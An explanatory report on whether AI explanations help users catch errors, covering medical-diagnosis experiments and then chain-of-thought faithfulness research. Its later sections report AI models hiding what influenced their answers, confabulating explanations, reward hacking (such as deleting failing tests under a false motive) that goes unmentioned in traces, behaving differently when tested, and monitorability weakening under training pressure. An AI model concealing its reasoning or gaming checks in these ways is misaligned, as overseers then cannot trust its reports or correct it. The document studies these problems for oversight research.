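In the largest of the recent medical experiments, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*) asked 623 people without medical training to judge whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs, and the AI classified ten of them correctly. One group saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. The others saw a heat map of the regions that influenced the prediction, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation.

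GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, wrote the explanations, but a different model made the diagnoses. The researchers gave GPT-4V each diagnosis, including the wrong ones, and asked for brief reasons, so the explanations were post hoc.

The table shows how each display changed participants' accuracy, in percentage points, compared with judging without AI. The last column, calculated from the two before it, gives the accuracy an AI would need for users to do better with that display than without AI.

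| Display | AI right | AI wrong | AI accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | 63% |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | 62% |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | 61% |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | 61% |

The displays that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. There were only two possible diagnoses, so each point of accuracy lost when the AI was wrong was a point of added agreement with it. Written explanations raised agreement with correct predictions by 4.8 points more than the prediction alone did, and agreement with wrong predictions by 6.5 points more.

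That pattern suggests that the explanations changed participants' response bias but not their discrimination. An approximate calculation supports this. If participants' unaided accuracy was 69.7% (the overall average) on both kinds of photograph, d′ was about 0.91 with the bare prediction and 0.92 with the written explanation. If people found the photographs the AI got wrong harder to judge unaided, both values would be lower but still almost equal.

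The explanations rarely invented features. More often, the features they cited were only partly present or hard to see. In one case, the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and its explanation was that one half did not match the other. The description was reasonable, but a lay person had no way of knowing that harmless moles can look like this. GPT-4V was instructed to list only criteria it was certain of, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made its tone more confident.

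*Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, also reports a gain of about 13% and a loss of about 21% for lay people. Zewe adds in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

### When explanations raise average accuracy

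Whether lay people do better on average with a written explanation than with a bare prediction depends on how often the AI is right. If p is the proportion of cases it gets right, the explanation changes average accuracy by

4.8p − 6.5(1 − p)

percentage points. This is positive when p is greater than 6.5/11.3, or about 58%. The AI in the experiment was right 83% of the time, so explanations raised the average by almost three points.

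At 58% accuracy, however, people would do better without the AI, since every display in the table helps only if the AI is more than 60% accurate. The calculation also assumes that people would react to explanations the same way whatever the AI's accuracy, which is unlikely.

The average combines cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong. When the AI is wrong, lay people's judgments are 6.5 percentage points less accurate with the explanation, however accurate the AI is overall. Over 1,000 cases with an AI that is right 95% of the time, explanations would add about 46 correct judgments and lose about three, all three among the 50 cases where the AI was wrong. Explanations therefore help a user who wants as many correct answers as possible, but they make a user who is there to catch the AI's errors worse at catching them.

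The exchange also depends on the stakes. Let r be the cost of an extra mistake when the AI is wrong, divided by the benefit of an extra correct judgment when it is right. The explanation is worth showing only if

4.8p > 6.5r(1 − p).

At the experiment's accuracy, r must be below 3.7, and at 95% accuracy it must be below 14. A missed melanoma could easily be more than 14 times as bad as an unnecessary doctor's visit, although the AI's errors include false alarms as well as missed cancers.

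### Physicians looking at skin conditions

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming up to three possible diagnoses from a photograph alone. Without AI, their first diagnosis was correct 11.5% of the time. With AI, this rose by 21.5 percentage points. The AI's wrong predictions had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy under any of the four displays, and the researchers describe the physicians as resilient.

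Low initial accuracy may explain part of this, since physicians who were right about one time in nine had little accuracy to lose. A physician who switches from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice without lowering their score.

The physicians also made limited use of good advice. The AI was right about 79% of the time, but with its help the physicians' first diagnosis was right only about 33% of the time, so they put at most about two in five of its correct suggestions first. They included many of the others lower down, since the share of cases with the correct diagnosis anywhere among their three diagnoses rose from 16.1% to about 60%. This looks more like general caution towards the AI than skill at spotting its errors.

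To separate expertise from task difficulty, Xu and colleagues gave the same cases to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did. One of their measures was the share of "deferential" participants, those who were correct only when the AI was. But someone who misdiagnoses the AI's error cases on their own also counts as deferential, so the measure partly reflects skill. The same problem affects their finding that deferential lay people had been less accurate without AI (65.8%, against 72.5% for the others).

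Written explanations raised the physicians' first-diagnosis accuracy by 17.7 points, compared with about 25.8 for the prediction alone. Zewe reports that clinicians in the published study also performed best with the prediction alone. In the preprint, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 20.7 points worse with the explanation to 4.4 points better, so the ranking is uncertain. Physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely with written explanations (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08).

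Specialists may gain a little more from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when they also had explanations. With the explanations, 34 of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change.

### Explanation formats in radiology

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer benefit for professionals. In the study, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked alone, and the others saw one of three kinds of output from OpenAI's GPT-4. The standard output gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The differential diagnosis listed five possible conditions in order of likelihood, with a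 short justification for each. The step-by-step explanation set out the reasoning that led to a single diagnosis.

The table's last two columns give the share of cases in which the radiologist's diagnosis matched GPT-4's first choice. They cover the two most natural combinations: a correct diagnosis with a correct explanation, and a wrong diagnosis with a flawed one.

| Output | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Matched correct diagnosis | Matched wrong diagnosis |
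|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75% | +5.0 points | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| Differential diagnosis | 65% | +2.5 points | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Step by step | 80% | +12.2 points | 90.8% | 30.4% |

Only the step-by-step explanation produced a statistically significant gain over working alone. It also beat the standard output by 7.2 points (interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

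The last two columns only weakly support that conclusion. Radiologists matched GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about equally often with the standard and step-by-step outputs, and d′ calculated from these columns is 1.79 for one and 1.84 for the other. Part of the gain came from GPT-4 itself, which diagnosed about one more case in 20 correctly when it reasoned step by step. That could account for up to five of the 7.2 points.

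The researchers adjusted for this in two ways. The step-by-step format still did better in a regression that controlled for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The format had no significant effect when they kept only cases where all three outputs were equally right or equally wrong, though this removed the cases where the AI's help had made the most difference. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists.

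The differential diagnosis clearly did harm when GPT-4's first choice was wrong. Radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 80% of cases when the explanation was also flawed, and in 63.3% when the explanation was correct. Students did well with explanations of every option in the experiment on law school admission questions, which may be because the options on an exam always include the right answer. GPT-4's list of five diagnoses left it out in four of 20 cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named conditions can look complete and discourage physicians from considering anything else.

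GPT-4 was wrong on only four or five cases with the step-by-step and standard outputs, so these comparisons rest on few errors. A match between a radiologist's diagnosis and GPT-4's also doesn't prove that the radiologist followed the advice, since some would have reached the same diagnosis alone.

### Chest X-rays and medical students

Doctors and students with some training in reading chest X-rays followed more wrong AI advice when it came with a written explanation than when it came with a heat map. In *Fool Me Once*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) showed 85 of them 80 images each, with advice that was right 70% of the time. For each set of 20 images, the advice came with no explanation, a heat map, a written explanation, or both. When the advice was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with the written explanation than with the heat map. Average accuracy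 across all images did not differ significantly between the four displays.

Kayser and colleagues had three radiologists rate how much of each explanation was factually correct. When the AI's advice was wrong but its explanation was relatively accurate, participants agreed with the AI 10.1% more often with the written explanation than with none. An explanation of this kind might correctly describe a shadow on the lung but draw a false diagnosis from it.

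Students early in their training may lose more than they gain from AI explanations. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, a randomised trial with 111 medical students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that misleading explanations significantly reduced diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. The lay people judging moles did benefit when the AI was right. If the students' result holds more widely, explanations would not be worthwhile for such users however accurate the AI was, though a trial of this size could easily miss a modest benefit.

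### Screening proposals without a known right answer

Many decisions people make with AI can't be checked against a known answer, such as a diagnosis. In *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues studied the first round of a competition run by MIT Solve, a programme that funds social enterprises. In the experiment, 228 evaluators decided which of 48 global health proposals should advance. They worked alone, with GPT-4's recommendation, or with the recommendation and a written rationale.

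The effect of the rationale depended on the grounds for rejection. It made no significant difference to how often evaluators followed the AI on objective criteria, which concern facts they can check in the application. On subjective criteria, which call for personal judgment and give evaluators less to check the AI against, they followed it 12 percentage points more often with the rationale.

A later paper from the experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports on 3,002 decisions. Evaluators made better decisions with either form of AI than alone, but adding the rationale to the recommendation did not improve their decisions further.

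The 2026 version is less favourable to explanations. It compares decisions with those of an independent expert panel, according to the abstract in TECHNIS's *Current Seminar*. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes its finding that the AI's recommendations improved decisions when given alone but not when given with rationales. The rationales led evaluators to follow more of the AI's mistaken rejections and to overrule it less often when it was wrong. The AI was counted as wrong when the panel disagreed with it, and nobody yet knows which of the rejected proposals would have succeeded.

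### Does expertise protect people?

The studies disagree about whether experience protects people from wrong advice. Among the mammogram readers, wrong suggestions were associated with a drop in accuracy of about 60 points for the least experienced and 37 for the most experienced. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers, who take X-ray images. Experience reduced the harm in both studies but didn't remove it. In the screening experiment, however, the rationales influenced experts and non-experts to a similar degree.

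Some of the disagreement may come from how studies define an expert. Lane and colleagues counted employees, sponsors and reviewers of MIT Solve as experts. Someone can know how the programme works without knowing whether an untested idea is good. By contrast, an experienced radiologist can often categorise a mammogram without the AI's suggestion. Similarly, in the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who said they knew the answer were the best at judging the AI when they saw only its answer.

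If this is right, a person's job title is a poor guide to whether they can catch an AI's errors, and their unaided accuracy on the same kind of case would be a better one. By that standard, the primary care physicians in the dermatology study were not experts at diagnosing rashes from a single photograph, so their apparent resistance to wrong advice is harder to attribute to knowledge.

### Making users suspicious

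A simple remedy is to remind people that the AI can be wrong. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* tested this with 175 students, who did an invented medical task in groups labelled "20%-wrong", "80%-correct" and "no-info". The first two labels describe the same accuracy. According to the paper's full title, warning people about the risk of error reduced how much of the AI's bias they acquired. To show that a warning helps people tell correct advice from wrong advice, a study would also have to find that they still accept correct advice about as often as they would without it.

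An explanation can make people suspect an AI of bias without helping them tell which of its predictions are wrong. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which participants read short biographies and an AI predicted whether each one described a teacher or a professor. Some explanations highlighted words related to the job, such as "research", and others highlighted gendered words, such as "she". Participants overruled the AI 4.5 percentage points more often when they saw the gendered words, but these decisions were no more accurate.

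Asking people to think about how much they trust the system has also had disappointing results. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, physicians who did this while using an AI's list of possible diagnoses were no more accurate than those who did not. They overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30%. The exercise gave them no feedback on whether their trust was too high, so it was unlikely to correct it.

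### Committing to a judgment first

Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. A doctor who has done so will at least notice a disagreement. In the team's experiments, some participants judged each image before seeing the AI's advice, while others saw the advice from the start and then reconsidered without it.

The evidence for this remedy is mixed. According to Columbia DBMI's account of the published study, clinicians deferred noticeably more when they saw the AI's suggestion first. In the preprint, showing AI advice first with a written explanation raised the share of physicians who deferred by 19 percentage points. But the study divided 153 physicians among eight groups of about 19, so the increase represents three or four people. Among lay people, the rise averaged 8.4 points and was not statistically significant.

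Whether people made their own judgment before or after seeing the AI's advice made no measurable difference to final accuracy in either population. According to the preprint's abstract, however, showing the advice first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong. If so, the benefit of judging first in those cases was either too small to measurably change overall accuracy or nearly offset by losses in other cases.

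People who make up their minds before seeing the AI's advice may also ignore it when it is right. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis but had little effect afterwards. Judging first may therefore suit situations where catching the AI's errors matters more than benefiting from its correct answers.

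### Withholding the recommendation

Cognitive forcing makes people work through a case before they can accept an answer. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) describes designs that withhold the AI's recommendation at first, sometimes while showing explanatory information. The paper argues that this information is of little use to someone weighing the alternatives, because it explains only the option the machine chose. It proposes that the system offer evidence for and against whichever hypotheses the person wants to consider.

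*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) tested this idea on a task in which people judged houses from features such as age, location and kitchen quality. Participants who received a recommendation checked the AI's explanation against the features and sometimes concluded that the AI was wrong. Those who saw the explanation but not the recommendation often ignored the explanation and relied on the features. Participants used the evidence most when the system presented it for each possible answer. When that evidence was misleading, many followed it to the wrong answer, so removing the recommendation had shifted their reliance from the AI's answer to its evidence.

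Xu and colleagues also suggest displays that adapt to the user. For instance, a display could ask people who defer heavily to the AI to state their confidence before they finalise a diagnosis, or arrange a second human opinion when the AI has changed someone's mind. Teng and colleagues call for training in critical appraisal. Neither study tested its proposal, so the effects on how people respond to correct and wrong advice remain unknown.

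### Adding evidence that users can compare

The most promising result for helping people tell correct advice from wrong advice comes from the chest X-ray study, where some participants saw written explanations combined with heat maps. When the AI was wrong, participants were 7.3 points more accurate with both than with text alone. Some of this gain came from greater caution, because when correct advice came with a poor explanation, they were 5.7 points less accurate with both than with text alone.

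There is also some evidence that combining written explanations with heat maps helps people tell correct advice from wrong advice. In cases where good explanations accompanied correct advice and poor ones accompanied wrong advice, participants were 6.3 points more accurate with the combination than with no explanation. Written explanations alone brought no such gain. A heat map shows where on the X-ray the model's prediction came from, so a clinician can compare that area with the finding described in the text. If the text describes fluid at the base of the lung but the map highlights the shoulder, the clinician can see that something is wrong.

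This check fails when a wrong answer comes with a good explanation. Participants tended to be less accurate with the combined explanations than with none when a good explanation accompanied wrong advice or a poor one accompanied correct advice, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Users also misjudged the systems' accuracy, rating the heat-map system 17% less accurate than the text system when the two were equally accurate.

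## When the displayed reasoning is not what produced the answer

An explanation can fit all the visible evidence and still misstate why the model gave its answer. In the chest X-ray study, clinicians could catch some faults by comparing the written explanation with the heat map. But even when the two agree, the finding in the text may not have affected the diagnosis. To learn what an answer depends on, someone has to change the input and check whether the answer changes.

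### Testing an explanation by changing the input

Researchers test whether an explanation is faithful by changing one factor in the input, then checking whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions that factor. If the answer changes but the explanation doesn't mention the factor, the explanation has omitted something that helped determine the answer.

Suppose a model is asked to pick the main gas in Venus's atmosphere from four options, and it correctly picks carbon dioxide. A researcher then adds a line to the question: "An astronomy professor thinks the answer is sulphur dioxide." The model now picks sulphur dioxide. In its trace, it correctly notes that Venus has clouds of sulphuric acid and that volcanoes release sulphur dioxide, then concludes that sulphur dioxide must be the main gas. The trace doesn't mention the professor's opinion, even though adding it was the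 only change to the question.

Models often give different answers to the same question, so a single changed answer could be chance, and researchers therefore test many questions. If the answer changes to the suggested option on 50 of 200 questions when the hint is added, and the trace mentions the professor in 20 of those 50, the disclosure rate is 20/50, or 40%. If five of those answers would have changed to the same option on a rerun without the hint, there was no influence to disclose in those five cases. Assuming none of their traces mentions the professor, the rate becomes 20/45, or 44%. The calculation leaves out the other 150 questions, where the hint had no visible effect.

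The test can expose an omission, but it can't prove that a trace is complete, since a trace that mentions the professor may leave out other influences. Someone also has to decide what counts as a mention. "The professor suggests sulphur dioxide" mentions the hint, but not that it determined the answer. These decisions can change the measured faithfulness rate considerably. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates spanning 12.9 percentage points.

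### What planted hints have revealed

Young traces the method to work from 2023. Miles Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert, and found that these swayed the models' answers without appearing in their explanations. Tamera Lanham and colleagues instead altered the reasoning, by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it, to see whether the answer depended on the text. How much it depended on the text varied widely from task to task.

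The models in those studies wrote out their reasoning because they were prompted to. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering, which seems to have helped. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention cues significantly more often than other models, even after accounting for false positives.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. According to Young, when a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Reasoning traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so length and detail are not evidence that a trace is complete.

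Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of the six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints included a user's suggested answer, information about how the answer would be graded, and a visual pattern. They changed the answer in 10,276 cases, or about 29% of the runs with a hint.

Disclosure rates in those cases ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Across models, the rate was 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency and 53.9% for hints that appealed to the user's opinion. The second figure is more worrying for ordinary users, who often reveal their opinions when they ask a question.

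Users of most commercial products would learn less than these figures suggest, because they don't see the trace. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this to mean that models recognise the hint's influence internally and suppress it in what they show. The figures don't establish suppression, since an answer is much shorter than a trace and leaves out most of it. The search may also have counted traces that noted a hint without attributing the answer to it.

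### Asking a model why it answered as it did

A user who can't see the reasoning trace can still ask the model to explain its answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much such an explanation reveals. They used a method they call Thought Injection, writing a reason into the model's reasoning so that they would know the reason for its answer.

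The researchers began with requests that produce predictable lists. When asked for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, the models included Einstein in over 99% of responses. The researchers then inserted a sentence at the start of the model's reasoning, so that the model would continue from it as if it had written the sentence itself. One version gave as the reason for leaving Einstein out that he was human and the writer hated humans. Another gave a plausible reason, that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name. After the model produced its list, they asked it why Einstein was missing.

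They did this for 50 requests, with 100 samples for each model and each type of reason. The table shows how often the expected item stayed in the list and how often the model's later explanation disclosed the injected reason.

| Model | Item kept, hateful reason | Item kept, plausible reason | Hateful reason disclosed | Plausible reason disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
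| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The injected text clearly influenced the lists, so the trace partly determined the answers. But the explanations rarely included the real reason when it was hateful. A typical substitute was that the list favoured scientists who worked mainly in the 20th century, or that it was meant to cover a range of fields.

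Some of the disclosure rates are probably too low. The paper describes asking the follow-up question only when the expected item has disappeared, but its results cover all 30,000 injected samples. DeepSeek-R1 kept the item in 43.6% of lists after a plausible reason, so it had no omission to explain in those cases. If every disclosure came from the lists that did change, the rate for those lists would be 35.3/56.4, or about 63%. The same correction raises the highest rate for hateful reasons only from 17.9% to 19.5%, so the main finding still holds.

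The criterion for disclosure was also strict, since an explanation passed only if it restated the injected reason and attributed the decision to it. And a sentence that researchers insert may not affect a model in the same way as reasoning the model produces itself. Still, at least one explanation that passed described an improper instruction in the model's private "think" section, which suggests the model could draw on its earlier reasoning when it answered.

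Thought Injection tests the explanation a model gives afterwards. Anyone who read the reasoning trace would see the hatred of humans written out, but a customer who sees only the list and the later explanation would think the model had made a reasonable editorial choice.

### Which steps in a trace matter

Even a reader with the full trace may struggle to tell which parts of it affected the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of individual steps in mathematical reasoning. At each point in a trace, they had the model continue 50 times and counted how often it reached the same final answer as the original. The importance of a step, which they call its advantage, is

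A = Q − V,

where V is the chance of reaching that answer before the step and Q is the chance after it.

While solving one geometry problem, the model wrote two sentences that look equally important to a reader but had different effects on its answer. The first said that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again, which had no effect on its chance of reaching its final answer. Later it wrote, "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A." That step uncovered a wrong sign and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

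Du and colleagues then asked other language models to pick out the steps that mattered. Capable models beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best performance that measurement noise allowed. A model trained specifically for the task came close to that limit when the final answer was wrong but remained far from it when the answer was right. The study didn't test people, who might do better or worse.

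The measure can understate how much the text matters. If a model would almost always write a certain line of working, that line has an advantage near zero even if the answer depends on it, because nearly every continuation supplies the same line again. When the researchers switched on a small model's thinking mode, the share of responses that were likely to end correctly from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. They conclude that the model had effectively solved these problems before it began to write. But a high chance of success at the start doesn't establish this, because someone who is good at long division also has a high chance of success and may still need to write out the working.

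Reasoning text that helps a model may also be hard for people to read. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) trained models on several kinds of reasoning text and asked 100 people to rate it. Long traces from DeepSeek R1 produced the most accurate models, but people rated these traces the least interpretable, giving them an average of 3.39 out of 5 for interpretability and 4.59 for mental effort. People found traces that split the question into parts significantly easier to interpret, but models trained on them were less accurate.

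Even incorrect traces could be useful for training. When Bhambri and colleagues trained models on correct answers paired with deliberately incorrect reasoning, the models did not necessarily become less accurate. A developer who wants accuracy may therefore need a different text from a user who wants a readable account, which is one reason companies produce summaries.

### Why the text and the computation diverge

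Some of a model's computation never appears in its text. An applicant's name or a user's opinion in the prompt can shift the probability of the model's next word without the model writing anything about it. Du and colleagues cite work by Boppana and colleagues on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. The later text resembles deliberation but doesn't change the answer. Researchers can sometimes find such unstated reasoning in the model's activations.

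New model designs could keep more of the reasoning out of the text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report from The Information that OpenAI's Astra model would use recurrent depth, which lets a model do some of its thinking outside the usual written sequence. If so, even a complete and accurate written trace would cover less of the model's reasoning.

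A justification written after the answer has a different weakness. The model produces a likely explanation for the text in front of it, and can do so without any record of the computation behind that text. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) examines an extreme case, in which researchers altered the internal state of six reasoning models so that a request for a haiku on one topic registered as a request for one on another topic, such as quarks or antibiotics. The alteration worked in all six when the researchers told the models to quote the request back. Asking such a model what it was told to do is no check on the error, because the reply comes from the same altered state.

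Summarising a trace adds another chance to lose a relevant fact. A trace might run to several pages and contain one sentence about the professor's opinion, which a second model could easily drop as incidental, even if everything in its summary is accurate. To use invented figures, if traces disclose an influence 60% of the time and summaries keep half of those disclosures, the user learns of it 30% of the time.

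### Training pressure on the text

Training can also change what a model writes about its behaviour without changing the behaviour to match. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Models sometimes learn shortcuts that score well without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues' training taught models to exploit hints this way, the models mentioned doing so in their traces less than 2% of the time. That training rewarded results and gave the models no particular reason to mention the hints.

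Penalising what the trace contains creates a more direct incentive. If a grader marks down attempts that openly discuss a shortcut, the model can raise its score by giving up the shortcut or by leaving it out of the trace. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run in which features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking rose by 26%, while the frequency of hacking-related words in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

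Anyone who judged the model by how often it discussed shortcuts would have thought it was improving. If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. The number with some mention fell from about 89 to 80, so a reader of the trace could still have caught nearly two thirds of the hacks at the end.

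Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which makes it more likely that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. The affected run was small and was not part of any production model, so its figures don't describe Gemini 4 Argon.

OpenAI reported a more reassuring result after it mistakenly let automated graders read the reasoning of the models they were scoring while training several of its released models. It found no clear evidence that this made the models harder to monitor. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, assessed the analysis in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* and mostly agreed with it.

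The main evidence was that access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and that a standard monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the monitorability score was unaffected. It did not rerun the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking, where the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts.

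The review explains how a rare but important change could escape these checks. Suppose the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader penalised only those, which would be 1.5% × 0.1% of all attempts, or 15 in every million. (The review prints a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) The model might learn to stop mentioning the desire while the monitorability score and the grader's average behaviour hardly changed. The reviewer thinks such suppression is plausible but unlikely, with a probability of perhaps 3%, and notes that OpenAI staff may have read enough traces to rule out this case.

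The Google and OpenAI findings are compatible because Google's run directly penalized signs of shortcuts in the reasoning, whereas OpenAI's graders could see the reasoning but seem to have made little use of it. Such mistakes are evidently hard to avoid, since Anthropic exposed reasoning to graders in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for three of its models, including Mythos.

Hiding the trace from the grader doesn't completely remove the pressure on it. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes how penalties on the answer can also change the reasoning. Each word depends on the words before it, so innocuous reasoning makes an innocuous answer more likely, and rewarding that answer also reinforces the reasoning. The Redwood review suggests that this effect, or training new models on the outputs of old ones, could plausibly matter more than the small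 amount of accidental grading.

All of these changes can happen without the model deliberately disguising its reasoning. Korbak, Carroll and Baker tested whether OpenAI's models could control their reasoning traces when asked to. They concluded that this ability is unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at present, but that training pressure could still do damage. Other developers' models may differ. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on this kind of control than any current model.

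### Do planted hints overstate the problem?

Many researchers think hint experiments understate how useful reasoning traces are for the most important purposes. A model can copy a suggested answer without reasoning through the problem, so it doesn't need to mention the suggestion. If the hint were a coded message that took a dozen steps to decipher, the model would probably have to write out those steps, and a reader would see them. A model has a fixed number of layers to compute each word, so a long calculation has to pass through the text.

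Scott Emmons and colleagues made this case in 2025. Dhoot repeated their work on 11 models from six families in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* and got a similar result, with unfaithfulness occurring mostly on easy tasks. Du and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. Nearly every response to hard competition problems contained at least one step that substantially changed the likely answer, while many responses to school arithmetic problems contained none.

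Percentages from hint tests are also hard to apply elsewhere, because few real questions come with a leaked answer and Young's disclosure rates cover only the cases where a hint worked. A rate of 40% therefore doesn't mean that 60% of ordinary traces are misleading. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution, citing a method for making explanations more faithful that improved results by 35 percentage points on planted hints but by only two on a more general set of questions.

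The reply is convincing for long plans. A coding agent that needed many steps to break into another system would probably have to write some of them down. Having to write steps down offers much less protection against undisclosed influences, which are often simple. A model doesn't need extended reasoning to mark down a job applicant because of a name or to agree with a user's stated opinion. Hint experiments most closely resemble these cases.

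Misconduct can also be as simple as deleting a failing test with one command. By the end of Google's run, the model was taking more than a third of its shortcuts without mentioning them. The trace might also include the necessary step but leave out the motive. For example, "Remove the outdated test" would describe the deletion accurately but give a false reason for it.

Which tasks count as hard also changes as models improve. Dhoot suggests that it would be safer to make models more capable by giving them longer traces than by making them large enough to do complex reasoning between one word and the next. Developers do not have to take that route, however. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute on 2 December 2026, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

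### What a user can find out

Careful reading helps people find errors in a trace, and participants in the study by Lim and colleagues found nearly all the mistakes planted in short, plain traces. But an unfaithful trace needn't contain a mistake. If the professor had suggested the right gas to a model that would otherwise have chosen wrongly, the trace could have supported carbon dioxide with true facts and valid logic. The user would have found no errors, even though the answer depended on the professor's suggestion.

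Users can learn more by asking again with something changed. Someone who wrote "I think it's sulphur dioxide" can start a new conversation and leave the opinion out. A customer who suspects a financial adviser model of favouring one bank can swap the banks' names and see whether the recommendation follows the name or the terms of the account. Neither test requires access to the trace or trust in the model's explanation of itself.

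Karvonen and colleagues automated the approach with a system called CHIVE, which looks for odd behaviour in a model's responses to real prompts, then edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma model was explaining a program that contained a random-number function, and it misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 responses. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", which suggested a range that the arithmetic didn't produce. When CHIVE renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30 responses. A programmer reading Gemma's explanation might not have suspected that the names were the cause.

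CHIVE also found less obvious causes. One model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the phrase became "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy. Some of the reasoning models CHIVE examined gave unfaithful traces on ordinary prompts, so the problem isn't confined to planted hints.

How many repetitions a user needs depends on the size of the effect. If a behaviour occurs at rate p₁ with the original input and p₂ with the altered one, the number of answers needed for each version is roughly

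n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

A user who compares a model's answers to two versions of a prompt may want an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the frequency of an answer changes from 75% to 25%, the test needs about 12 answers to each version, which a patient user could collect. If changing the name on a CV raises the rejection rate from 30% to 40%, the test needs about 350 answers to each version. An employer that screens thousands of applications could run that test, but a rejected applicant could not.

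The user also has to guess what to change. CHIVE runs five to 15 experiments on each behaviour, which costs one or two dollars with a leading model as the investigator. An edit can alter several things at once. For example, a new name on a CV might suggest a different age as well as a different ethnicity, so the result would show that the name matters but not why. Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of the resulting explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong.

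Some behaviour is hard to repeat. A user can't ask an agent to redo a week of work several hundred times, or to send the same email to a customer twice. A model that drops a hidden objective during tests might also respond differently to a long series of nearly identical questions, because the series looks like a test.

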